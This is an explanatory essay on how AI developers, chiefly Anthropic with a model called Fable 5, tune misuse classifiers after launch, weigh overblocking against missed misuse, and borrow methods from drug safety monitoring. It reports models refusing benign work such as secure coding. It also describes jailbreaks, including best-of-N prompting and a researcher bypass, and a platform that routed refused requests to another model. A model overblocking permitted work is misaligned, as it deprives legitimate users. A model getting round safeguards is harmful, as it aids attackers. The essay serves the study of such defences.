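# Adjusting AI safeguards after deployment in response to misuse and overblocking

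## What is being adjusted, and which two errors does it trade?

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use of a model once people outside the company can reach it. Misuse means using a model for a purpose its developer prohibits outright, such as writing ransomware or building a biological weapon. The knowledge involved usually has harmless uses too. Nurses, biology students and security engineers all ask questions that resemble an attacker's, so a safeguard that stops misuse also stops some legitimate work, which is called overblocking. A company cannot get the balance right before release because it does not yet know what users will ask or how attackers will try to get past its safeguards, so it keeps revising them after launch.

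Much of the public record of such revisions concerns Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, with some restrictions lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

### The layers of a safeguard

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic protects Fable 5 in several ways because no single defence is perfect. Refusal training trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run beside the model and decide which requests and answers to let through. Anthropic makes its classifiers by prompting Claude models or training them further for the task, and combines them with human review. Offline monitoring happens later and looks for patterns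 across many requests, such as an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. To support this monitoring, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Access rules determine who may use the model and under which restrictions.

After launch, companies mostly revise the classifiers, because these are separate from the model and can be replaced without retraining it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic built a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks.

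*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such system works, which Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a detector that needs very little compute scores the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word). If that score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which needs more compute, checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the detector and 0.45 on the classifier, to determine whether the answer goes out. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, the detector escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 escalations.

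The developer separately chooses what the user sees at that point. The simplest option is a refusal, but for Fable 5 Anthropic chose a fallback in which a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can include many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with a per-request rate.

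### Two errors and a safety margin

A classifier's score is an estimate, and the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap. Wherever the company sets the threshold, some legitimate requests will score above it and be blocked (false positives), and some harmful ones will score below it and get through (false negatives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

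An early Anthropic system shows how a company can set the trade-off between missed misuse and overblocking. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) while false positives stayed under set limits. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The policy decision was how many false positives to allow, and this constrained how many jailbreaks the system could catch. On 5,000 conversations from Claude's own website, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

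Better engineering can reduce both errors at once. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on the share of production traffic each refused and on how often paid attackers found a serious vulnerability. The oldest refused 0.073% of traffic, and attackers found 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts; the newest refused 0.050%, and they found 0.005. But the system before the newest refused only 0.036%, with 0.0088 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, so in the last step Anthropic accepted more refusals in exchange for robustness. The comparison is rough because the attackers worked under changing bounties and questions, the systems guarded different models, and the newest system's vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

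Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives with Fable 5. It set its cyber classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably benign, called the safety margin, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the margin catches harmful requests that look more innocent than most. Second, a jailbreak that fools the classifier only slightly unlocks only requests in the margin, few of which are dangerous. The margin protects less against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

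Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and users noticed. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complaining that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Security veteran Matt Suiche found that just asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

### A written scope: four kinds of cyber request

A classifier needs a rule that defines what to look for. When Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 in July 2026, after a weeks-long suspension, it published the rule for cybersecurity in unusual detail. The rule sorts requests into four categories, two of which are dual use, meaning that the same activity serves attackers and defenders.

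| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
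| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Defenders also do some of the prohibited activities, but Anthropic put these activities in the top category because they help attackers far more than they help defenders. In the high-risk category, a legitimate request and a criminal one can have identical wording and differ only in who is asking and with whose permission. A classifier that reads text can't reliably determine either.

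The scope also determines what counts as an error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as the classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and a false negative as the classifier failing to catch in-scope content. Blocking a penetration tester who has the system owner's permission is not an error under these definitions, because the rule puts penetration testing in scope, but it is a false positive if the test is whether the work is legitimate. A company can therefore accurately report a low error rate while a whole profession rightly finds its product unusable. Suiche's complaint is simpler, because secure coding is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses.

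Anthropic defines the high-risk vulnerability finding in the table by what other widely available models cannot do. Each time a competitor improves, some requests therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even if no one edits the table. The classifier will not reflect this change until someone retrains it.

### Five things a company can change

The most visible adjustment is to the written rule on what is in scope. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to add detailed exemptions for benign uses. A company can also keep the rule and change the score at which the classifier fires, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Or it can change the classifier's training, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities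 despite its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged benign coding and debugging more often.

How a safeguard responds can be adjusted separately. Fable 5 launched with a further safeguard, against using the model to develop frontier AI, that worked without telling the user. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the system would modify the prompt or steer the model internally to make its help less effective, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the hidden method within 48 hours. It recorded the replacement, a fallback to an Opus model, in the change log of its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

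A company can also change which users a safeguard applies to. Mythos 5 is a deliberate example. In a less comfortable one, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026, so the quality of the rule, threshold and training made no difference there.

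"We changed the filter" can refer to any of these changes, which have different consequences. If the rule has narrowed, the company now permits something it used to forbid, and the classifier may be no more accurate than before. If the threshold has gone up, both legitimate users and attackers are blocked less often. Retraining may make the classifier better at telling these two groups apart, so that legitimate users benefit without more harm getting through, or it may simply make the classifier stricter. Replacing refusals with fallbacks can reduce complaints without changing any of the classifier's judgements.

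The release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026 combined several of these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted that Anthropic used "improved our safeguards" to mean that users were less likely to trigger them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the cyber improvement in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. These are different quantities, since interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model also reports a wider safety margin, chosen because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks. The narrower rule, the wider margin and a more precise classifier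 all affected the reported percentage, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

The biology figure is similarly imprecise. In August, Anthropic described 85% as the fall in biology-related fallbacks in its tests, but in September it described the same figure as the fall in safeguard firings on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine.

### Base rates: an invented example

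The relative number of the two errors depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, which no threshold controls. For example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Requests per day | Blocked | Let through |
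|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate (9,999,000) | about 50,000 | about 9,949,000 |

The classifier sounds accurate, and yet fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct: 950 out of roughly 51,000. The reason is that legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. If b is the base rate, c the share of harmful requests caught and f the share of legitimate requests blocked, the share of blocks that are correct is

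b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

With the invented figures, this comes to about 1.9%. Cutting f tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to about 16%. A tenfold rise in the number of attackers would have the same effect with no change to the classifier, which is why a safeguard can look far more precise during an attack than in an ordinary week. For half of all blocks to be correct, the classifier could block only about one legitimate request in 10,500.

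The invented safeguard may still be worth its 50,000 interruptions, depending on how much damage the 950 attempts it stopped would have done. Its false positives are much easier to find than its misses. A reviewer who samples the blocked requests will find false positives almost at once. The 50 misses are among nearly 10 million requests that went through, about one in every 199,000, so a random sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them.

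Medicine has long dealt with harms too rare for testing to find. Before regulators approve a drug, its maker tests it on volunteers, commonly a few thousand or fewer. That is enough to show whether the drug works and to reveal common side effects, but if the drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will be harmed. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will be. Regulators and manufacturers therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance, and revise the official prescribing information when the evidence warrants it. Testing before a model's launch also leaves gaps, but attackers deliberately look for them. On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, had spent over 1,000 hours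 on the model's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model because of the narrower bypass that Amazon's researchers had found.

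## How do drug regulators get from scattered reports to a changed label?

Cetirizine (Zyrtec) is an antihistamine for hay fever and hives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for prescription use in December 1995 and for over-the-counter sale in November 2007. In May 2025, the agency announced a new warning that people who stop taking the drug after months or years of daily use may develop severe itching. The notice, FDA (2025), gives enough detail to follow the case from the reports to the label.

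### From 209 reports to a warning

The evidence came from 209 cases reported to the agency between April 2017 and July 2023. Most of these patients had taken cetirizine, and the rest had taken levocetirizine, a closely related drug. Users sent in 182 of the reports. Forty-eight cases involved disability, three involved a hospital stay, and two involved thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

Itching is common, so 209 reports of it would prove little without the pattern they shared. The itching began one to five days after the last dose, in patients who had not had it before they first took the drug. Of the 106 who said how long they had taken it, 97 had taken it for more than three months. The strongest evidence came from 93 people who restarted the drug and then stopped again, because the itching returned in 92 of them. Doctors call this a rechallenge, and it works like a small experiment in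 which each patient serves as their own comparison. The proportion is probably somewhat inflated, since people whose itching did not return had less reason to report it, but chance is a poor explanation for the result.

The FDA concluded that the evidence supported a causal link, although it did not know the mechanism. The reaction looks rare, given that Americans bought about 62.7 million packages without prescription in 2022 alone. But the FDA could not work out how likely it is, because package sales don't show how many people took the medicine, and nobody knows how many people itched and never reported it. Twenty-two months after the last report in its count, the agency revised the prescription label and said it would ask manufacturers to add the warning to the non-prescription packs.

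### What the reports leave out

These cases reached the FDA through a spontaneous reporting system, which relies on patients and doctors to report suspected links voluntarily instead of searching for cases. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The American database was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 2026, when the agency moved its data into a successor called AEMS. Britain still uses the Yellow Card scheme it set up in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, and the European Union uses EudraVigilance. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the system received 1.77 million reports on marketed medicines in 2025, about three-quarters of them spontaneous. The reports concerned about 1.13 million cases, because one case can produce an initial report and several follow-ups.

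None of these databases records how many people took a drug without trouble. *A real-world disproportionality analysis of cyclosporine* notes that this gap in FAERS makes the number of people exposed hard to estimate. An analyst therefore cannot calculate a drug's risk by dividing injuries by users.

The count of injuries is incomplete too. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with an independent count of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Analysts can't correct for this with a single factor, because the unreported share varies with the severity of the reaction, the age of the drug and how much attention the drug is getting.

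Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2007 the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine in New Zealand changed the inactive ingredients of its tablets but not the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) write in *Thyroxine* that the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports on the medicine in 30 years, and that the reporting rate rose nearly 2,000-fold over the next 18 months. Press and television coverage drove much of the increase. Some of the patients in these reports may well have reacted to the new tablets, but the reports were not enough to establish how many.

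### Comparing reports with reports

Analysts do not know how many people took a drug, so they compare its reports with the reports on other drugs. If the drug does not cause an event, that event should make up about the same share of its reports as of other drugs' reports. Searching for events that make up an unusually large share is called disproportionality analysis.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
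|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under study | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 400 (c) | 98,600 (d) | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the reports on the drug, divided by its share of the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) / (400 / 99,000) = 4.95.

*Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* names this as the measure the British regulator uses on Yellow Card data. Many analysts still apply the screening rule that Evans and colleagues (2001) proposed for it, under which a drug and an event deserve a closer look if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. The invented drug passes easily, with 20 reports and a chi-squared of about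 60. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* adds the condition that the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval must exceed 1. The invented drug also meets this condition, with an interval from 3.2 to 7.7.

A PRR of 4.95 does not mean that the drug makes the event five times as likely, because a drug with few other side effects will have a high ratio for whichever one it does have. Publicity also distorts the ratio. If a television programme prompted 20 more patients on the drug to report the event, the ratio would rise to 9.7 even though the drug was no more dangerous than before.

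Small counts cause a different problem. Suppose a new drug has one report of a very rare event, where its share of the database would lead an analyst to expect 0.01. The observed count is then 100 times the expected one, on the strength of a single report. Bayesian methods correct for this by pulling estimates towards "no association", strongly when there are few reports and weakly when there are many. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses one called the information component:

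IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)].

For the single report, the added halves cut the ratio inside the brackets from 100 to 2.9. For the drug in the table, with 20 reports against an expected 4.2, they cut it only from 4.8 to 4.4. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which FDA analysts have long used, serves the same purpose but uses the whole database to estimate how much to shrink the ratio. Neither method can correct for under-reporting or the effect of publicity.

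Regulators therefore use the statistics only to choose what people should read. In 2025 European regulators produced 14,555 statistical monitoring reports on 2,799 substances. From these and other sources, such as the scientific literature, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) picked out 1,201 potential signals for its staff to review in detail. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed risk and justifies further checking. The EMA's safety committee, known as PRAC, assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the EMA and 27 from national regulators. If those 33 came from roughly the same year's reviews, fewer than 3% of the agency's potential signals reached the committee. Most of the agency's alarms are false, like most of the blocks in the invented classifier example above, but a false alarm here takes some hours of an expert's time and doesn't deprive any patient of a medicine.

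### Counting cases in health records

Active surveillance supplies the missing count of people who took a drug. Analysts search medical records or insurance claims instead of waiting for reports, and these records include people who came to no harm as well as those who did. The FDA does this through Sentinel, which grew out of a law Congress passed in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep the records on their own computers in a common format, run the FDA's queries there and send back mostly summary results.

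Such records helped regulators assess a risk of semaglutide, the active substance in Ozempic and Wegovy. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025), the first Danish reports of NAION, an eye condition that can destroy vision, arrived in the summer of 2024. By the end of May 2025 the agency had 28 reports, too few to estimate the risk. After two studies based on Denmark's national health registers, the agency pressed PRAC to review the question. In June 2025 the committee concluded that NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide. The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) cites several large studies suggesting that the drug roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, which means about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take it for a year.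 The process took about a year and gave patients an estimate of the risk, which the FDA could not give for cetirizine.

Searches of health records can find side effects that are not yet on a drug's label and still miss known ones. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested a method that compares each patient's periods on a drug with their periods off it. In British records from 1997 and 1998, the method flagged 14 pairs of drug and side effect, five of which were not yet on the drug's label. It missed the tendon inflammation caused by the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which was already on the label, and detected it only in records from 2017 and 2018.

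When records grow every week, analysts are tempted to test them every week, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing the accumulating data five times at equal intervals has about a 14% chance of producing at least one, and testing it 20 times has about a 25% chance. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, avoids this increase by using a stricter threshold that accounts for all the tests together.

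A simple version compares two hypotheses, that the drug has no effect and that it doubles the rate of some event. Let m be the number of events that analysts would expect by now if the drug had no effect, and c the number they have seen. The data favour doubling over no effect by the factor

2^c × e^(−m).

The analysts raise an alarm if this factor ever reaches 20. When the drug has no effect, the factor behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, so the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however often the analysts look. With five events expected, the analysts need 12 to raise the alarm, two more than they would need for a single test at the 5% level, which allows only one look. Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) developed a variant for drug and vaccine monitoring that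 does not require analysts to choose the size of the effect beforehand.

Sequential tests control only for chance. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, the test will flag the drug for harm caused by the illness.

### How much evidence the law asks for

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017), which collects the rules of US federal agencies, requires manufacturers to warn of any clinically significant hazard once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if causation has not been proven. Other parts of the label have different standards.

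| Part of a US label | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| List of adverse reactions | Some basis to believe that the drug causes the reaction |
| Warnings and precautions | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
| Contraindications (when not to use the drug) | A known hazard, not a theoretical one, whose risk clearly outweighs any benefit |
| Boxed warning, the most prominent kind | Ordinarily clinical data; serious harm to animals can suffice where there are none |
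| Claim that the drug works | Substantial evidence, for most drugs from well-controlled studies |

FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) suggests seven factors for judging whether evidence is reasonable. Reviewers can ask how often people report the reaction, whether it is more common on the drug than in the comparison groups of controlled trials, and whether it increases with the dose. They can also ask whether it fits the drug's pharmacology and the timing of treatment, what happens when patients stop and restart the drug, and whether related drugs cause it. The cetirizine reports gave strong evidence on timing and restarting but none on pharmacology. They also became more numerous with longer use, which resembles a dose effect.

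The guidance assigns no weights to these considerations. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that how much evidence counts as reasonable is open to interpretation. It also cites a review of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, about two-thirds of which relied on spontaneous reports. The agency approves hundreds of safety-related label changes a year but, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, does not document how its panels combine the evidence into a decision. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether two drugs with similar evidence get similar treatment.

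A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* lets a company with new information add or strengthen a warning in the main text as soon as the FDA has received its application. The agency reviews that change afterwards, but it must approve the removal of a warning in advance.

In 2008, the FDA limited this exception to newly acquired information with sufficient evidence of a causal association (Federal Register, 2008). The consumer group Public Citizen had objected that this would delay early warnings. It argued that the standard of evidence for allowing a company to warn at once need not be the same as the standard for requiring it to warn. The usual reply is that warnings based on thin evidence crowd out the important ones and frighten patients away from useful drugs. The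 FDA kept a single standard. Public Citizen's distinction is still useful for AI companies, because whether a company may act now is a separate question from whether it must.

### How long a label change takes

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) describes the European process. A regulator or company that detects a signal first checks whether the evidence justifies going further. When a regulator has validated a signal, a designated expert or national authority confirms it, and the EMA's safety committee, PRAC, decides how urgent it is. PRAC can close the case, ask for more data or recommend a change to the label. If it asks the manufacturer for data, the company usually has two months to reply, and PRAC has another 60 days to assess the answer. The EMA publishes the recommendation within a month of the meeting, and in its example companies then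 had two or three months to submit the new wording. A case that goes through all these steps at the usual pace takes seven or eight months from PRAC's first discussion to the company's submission. PRAC can shorten the timetable for urgent signals.

Many signals move faster. *A description of signals during the first 18 months* found that PRAC's early decisions took a mean of 75 days but a median of 30, and that 43% were made at the first meeting. The median was zero days for decisions to write directly to health professionals. Other signals are slower, and 21 of the 60 in the 2025 figures were still under assessment at the end of the year. Of the 39 that PRAC had settled, 26 led to a label update.

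The longest delay often comes before a regulator has a signal to discuss. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives dates for three drugs sold in the United States whose labels did not mention a serious side effect at launch. The antibiotic telithromycin had been on sale for 21 months when the FDA issued advice about severe liver injury, and the warning reached the label five months later. For pancreatitis in patients taking the diabetes drug exenatide, the intervals were 30 months and three months. The label of the stop-smoking drug varenicline carried a warning about suicidal behaviour within two years of launch, two months after the FDA's first advice. Three drugs are only an illustration, but *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) covers all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third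 were later withdrawn or were the subject of a new boxed warning or a safety communication, and the median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A company that runs an AI safeguard has the same basic problem as a drug regulator. Testing before launch misses rare harms, the evidence that arrives afterwards is biased, and the company must act before that evidence is complete. Several of the regulator's methods apply directly. Quick screening followed by expert review works for flagged conversations as well as for drug reports. Sequential testing suits a company that checks its false-positive rate every day.

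However, drug regulators and AI companies are missing different data. A drug regulator receives reports of injuries without knowing how many people took the drug. An AI company can count its requests and blocks exactly for as long as it keeps the logs, which for Fable 5 is 30 days, but it seldom learns what a user did with an answer. Company staff have little use for disproportionality analysis because they can calculate the rate of blocks directly. Outsiders who see only public complaints can't calculate that rate, just as a FAERS analyst can't calculate the rate of injuries. A hundred angry posts from security researchers could mean that a filter constantly blocks their requests or that they post a lot.

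Voluntary reporting also works for overblocking but not for misuse. Most of the cetirizine reports came from the people who were itching, and users have the same motive to complain when a filter blocks their legitimate work. Users who got help with ransomware will not report it, and their victims are unlikely to know which model wrote the code.

The largest difference between drug side effects and AI misuse is that attackers adapt. A side effect does not change because a regulator has described it, so reports from 2017 and 2023 can support the same conclusion. People who want to misuse a model look for weaknesses, share them and move on when the company closes one, so last month's rate of successful misuse may be a poor predictor of next month's. However, confirming a jailbreak does not take 209 reports, because staff can try the reported method themselves and know within hours whether it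 works. The FDA had to infer causation from other people's accounts.

By law, the FDA posts a quarterly list of drugs with potential safety signals before it knows whether the risks are real. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says that a listing does not mean the FDA has found that the drug causes the risk, or that patients should stop taking it. The list can cause needless worry but does not make a drug more toxic, whereas a public list of suspected holes in an AI filter would help attackers until the company closed them. An AI company could still publish the date and general type of a signal immediately and withhold the attack method.

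An AI company can act faster than a drug regulator. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards within 48 hours and another in under three weeks, while the European procedure can take most of a year. A change that the company can reverse quickly also needs less evidence than one that will stand for years. But frequent changes make evidence out of date, so some of it must be collected again after each change. The FDA could pool six years of reports because cetirizine stayed the same. Anthropic changed its safeguards several times between June and September 2026, so a complaint from July may concern a filter that no longer exists.

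A warning label informs a doctor, who can still prescribe the drug, whereas a filter takes the decision away from the user. A block therefore resembles a contraindication more than a warning, and American rules reserve contraindications for known hazards that clearly outweigh any benefit. Blocking probably benign requests as a safety margin would fail that test. But the test assumes that the same patient bears the risk and gets the benefit. When someone misuses a model, the risk falls on strangers, who have no doctor weighing it for them. That is a good reason to block on weaker evidence than a contraindication needs, though the drug rules provide no standard for how much weaker.

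Drug companies monitor their own products, as AI companies do, but the reports go into a public authority's database and a committee outside the company recommends what to do. PRAC's recommendations normally cover every product that contains the substance, including generic copies made by other firms. An AI company typically holds the logs, decides what counts as an error and chooses the remedy, and no equivalent committee applies a finding about one company's model to competitors' models.

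From February 2018 to December 2025, the EMA ran a pilot in which companies monitored the EudraVigilance database for selected substances. Companies sent in 61 standalone notifications of signals, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The results suggest that a manufacturer's own monitoring is a weak substitute for someone else's, even when both can see the same reports. They do not show that companies hid anything, because regulators were searching the same database and may have found signals first, and companies could raise concerns by other routes. Monitoring AI systems differs in that only the developer can see the logs.

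### Proposals to monitor AI as regulators monitor drugs

The idea of borrowing from drug safety began in medicine, where Peter Embi (2021) proposed "algorithmovigilance", the systematic monitoring of health care algorithms for harmful and unequal effects after hospitals start using them. Stein and Dunlop (2023), in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, extended the comparison to general-purpose AI models. They recommended FDA-style oversight throughout a model's life, with regulators who can demand safety evidence, independent evaluators, and developers who carry the burden of proof. The EU's AI Act contains a version of this oversight. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

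Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the FDA's model fits AI. They argue that the product is hard to define because many parties build on and alter a model after its release. They also argue that nobody can yet list the possible harms, let alone estimate their likelihood, and that some of the risks could spread from one system or user to others. They are criticizing approval before sale, and part of their criticism does not apply to monitoring after sale, since regulators monitor drugs precisely because they cannot list every harm beforehand. The product would still be hard to define, because a regulator that received a report about Fable 5 would need to know which classifier was running that day, under which rule and for which kind of account.

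Medical devices offer a partial test of incident reporting for AI, because the FDA already collects injury and malfunction reports on devices that contain it. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on about 950 such devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety. The system developed around equipment that breaks, and it works poorly for software that keeps running while its accuracy declines on new kinds of patient. Simply collecting reports of AI incidents would probably be insufficient for the same reason.

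Software security may be a better model for jailbreaks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it concerns. This approach suits flaws that staff can reproduce on demand. It suits overblocking less well, because the harm depends on how often a filter interrupts legitimate work, which a single example cannot show.

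Most of these schemes also track harm from using a product but not harm from going without it. The European Medicines Agency defines a signal to include beneficial as well as adverse effects, but it counts only adverse reactions when monitoring its EudraVigilance database. The database does not track patients who went without a useful drug because a warning scared them. The AI Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. If a filter stopped thousands of nurses from getting answers to ordinary questions, that would rarely meet the definition, so the evidence of overblocking stays with the company and its users.

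## What can a lab learn from use in the field about misuse and overblocking?

An AI company can count exactly how many requests it blocks, but it cannot tell from the count which blocks were mistakes or which allowed requests did harm. To find that out, staff have to read conversations, investigate accounts, pay people to attack the model and listen to complaints. These methods find overblocking far more reliably than misuse.

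### Reading the logs afterwards

A safety classifier has to decide while the user waits. Offline monitoring examines stored conversations later, when more time and computing power are available. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this makes offline monitors more accurate, although they act too late to stop an answer. The company planned to use them to estimate how often dangerous exchanges got past the classifiers, find new jailbreaks and measure the false-positive rate.

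Stored logs also let a monitor compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt until one gets past the safeguards. The attack is easier to recognize from several hundred versions sent by one account in an afternoon than from a single version, which may look like an oddly worded question.

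Monitors of this kind look for patterns that somebody has already described. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody has thought of. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, a model labels each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few people. Analysts see the labelled groups instead of the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam with Clio. They also compared its groups with the existing classifiers' flags and found harmless topics the classifiers flagged too often and harmful ones they missed. Anthropic has since used Clio in its misuse investigations and for its published statistics on how people use Claude at work.

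To protect privacy, Clio discards activity that does not form a group, so it misses the rare, serious misuse that the strictest safeguards exist to stop, such as one person planning a biological attack.

### Following the people behind the requests

Threat intelligence starts from a suspicious event and traces it to the people responsible and their other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from Russian espionage to a network of dating apps on which Claude wrote the messages of more than 4,700 invented people.

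Investigating a successful block can reveal misuse that a count of blocks would miss. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to find mutations that would help the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had also set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

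Other cases involved work that the classifier let through. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The customer had reached it through a reseller whose logins used the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The classifier did not block the work because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. It also did little to stop two researchers who were redesigning toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, since the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's definition, these cases are not misses because the content was outside the classifier's scope, but they provide evidence about whether that scope is right, which measuring the classifier's accuracy could not.

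Some misuse can't be detected from any single exchange, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time has little chance of stopping it. The instructions for the dating apps read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and nothing in a conversation showed that the customer believed the other person was human. A Russian buyer evading export controls sent requests for price quotes and tender documents that each looked routine.

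Investigations cannot establish how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical. It came closest to providing a total against which to measure misuse when it swept 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not publish how many of the rest it considered dangerous.

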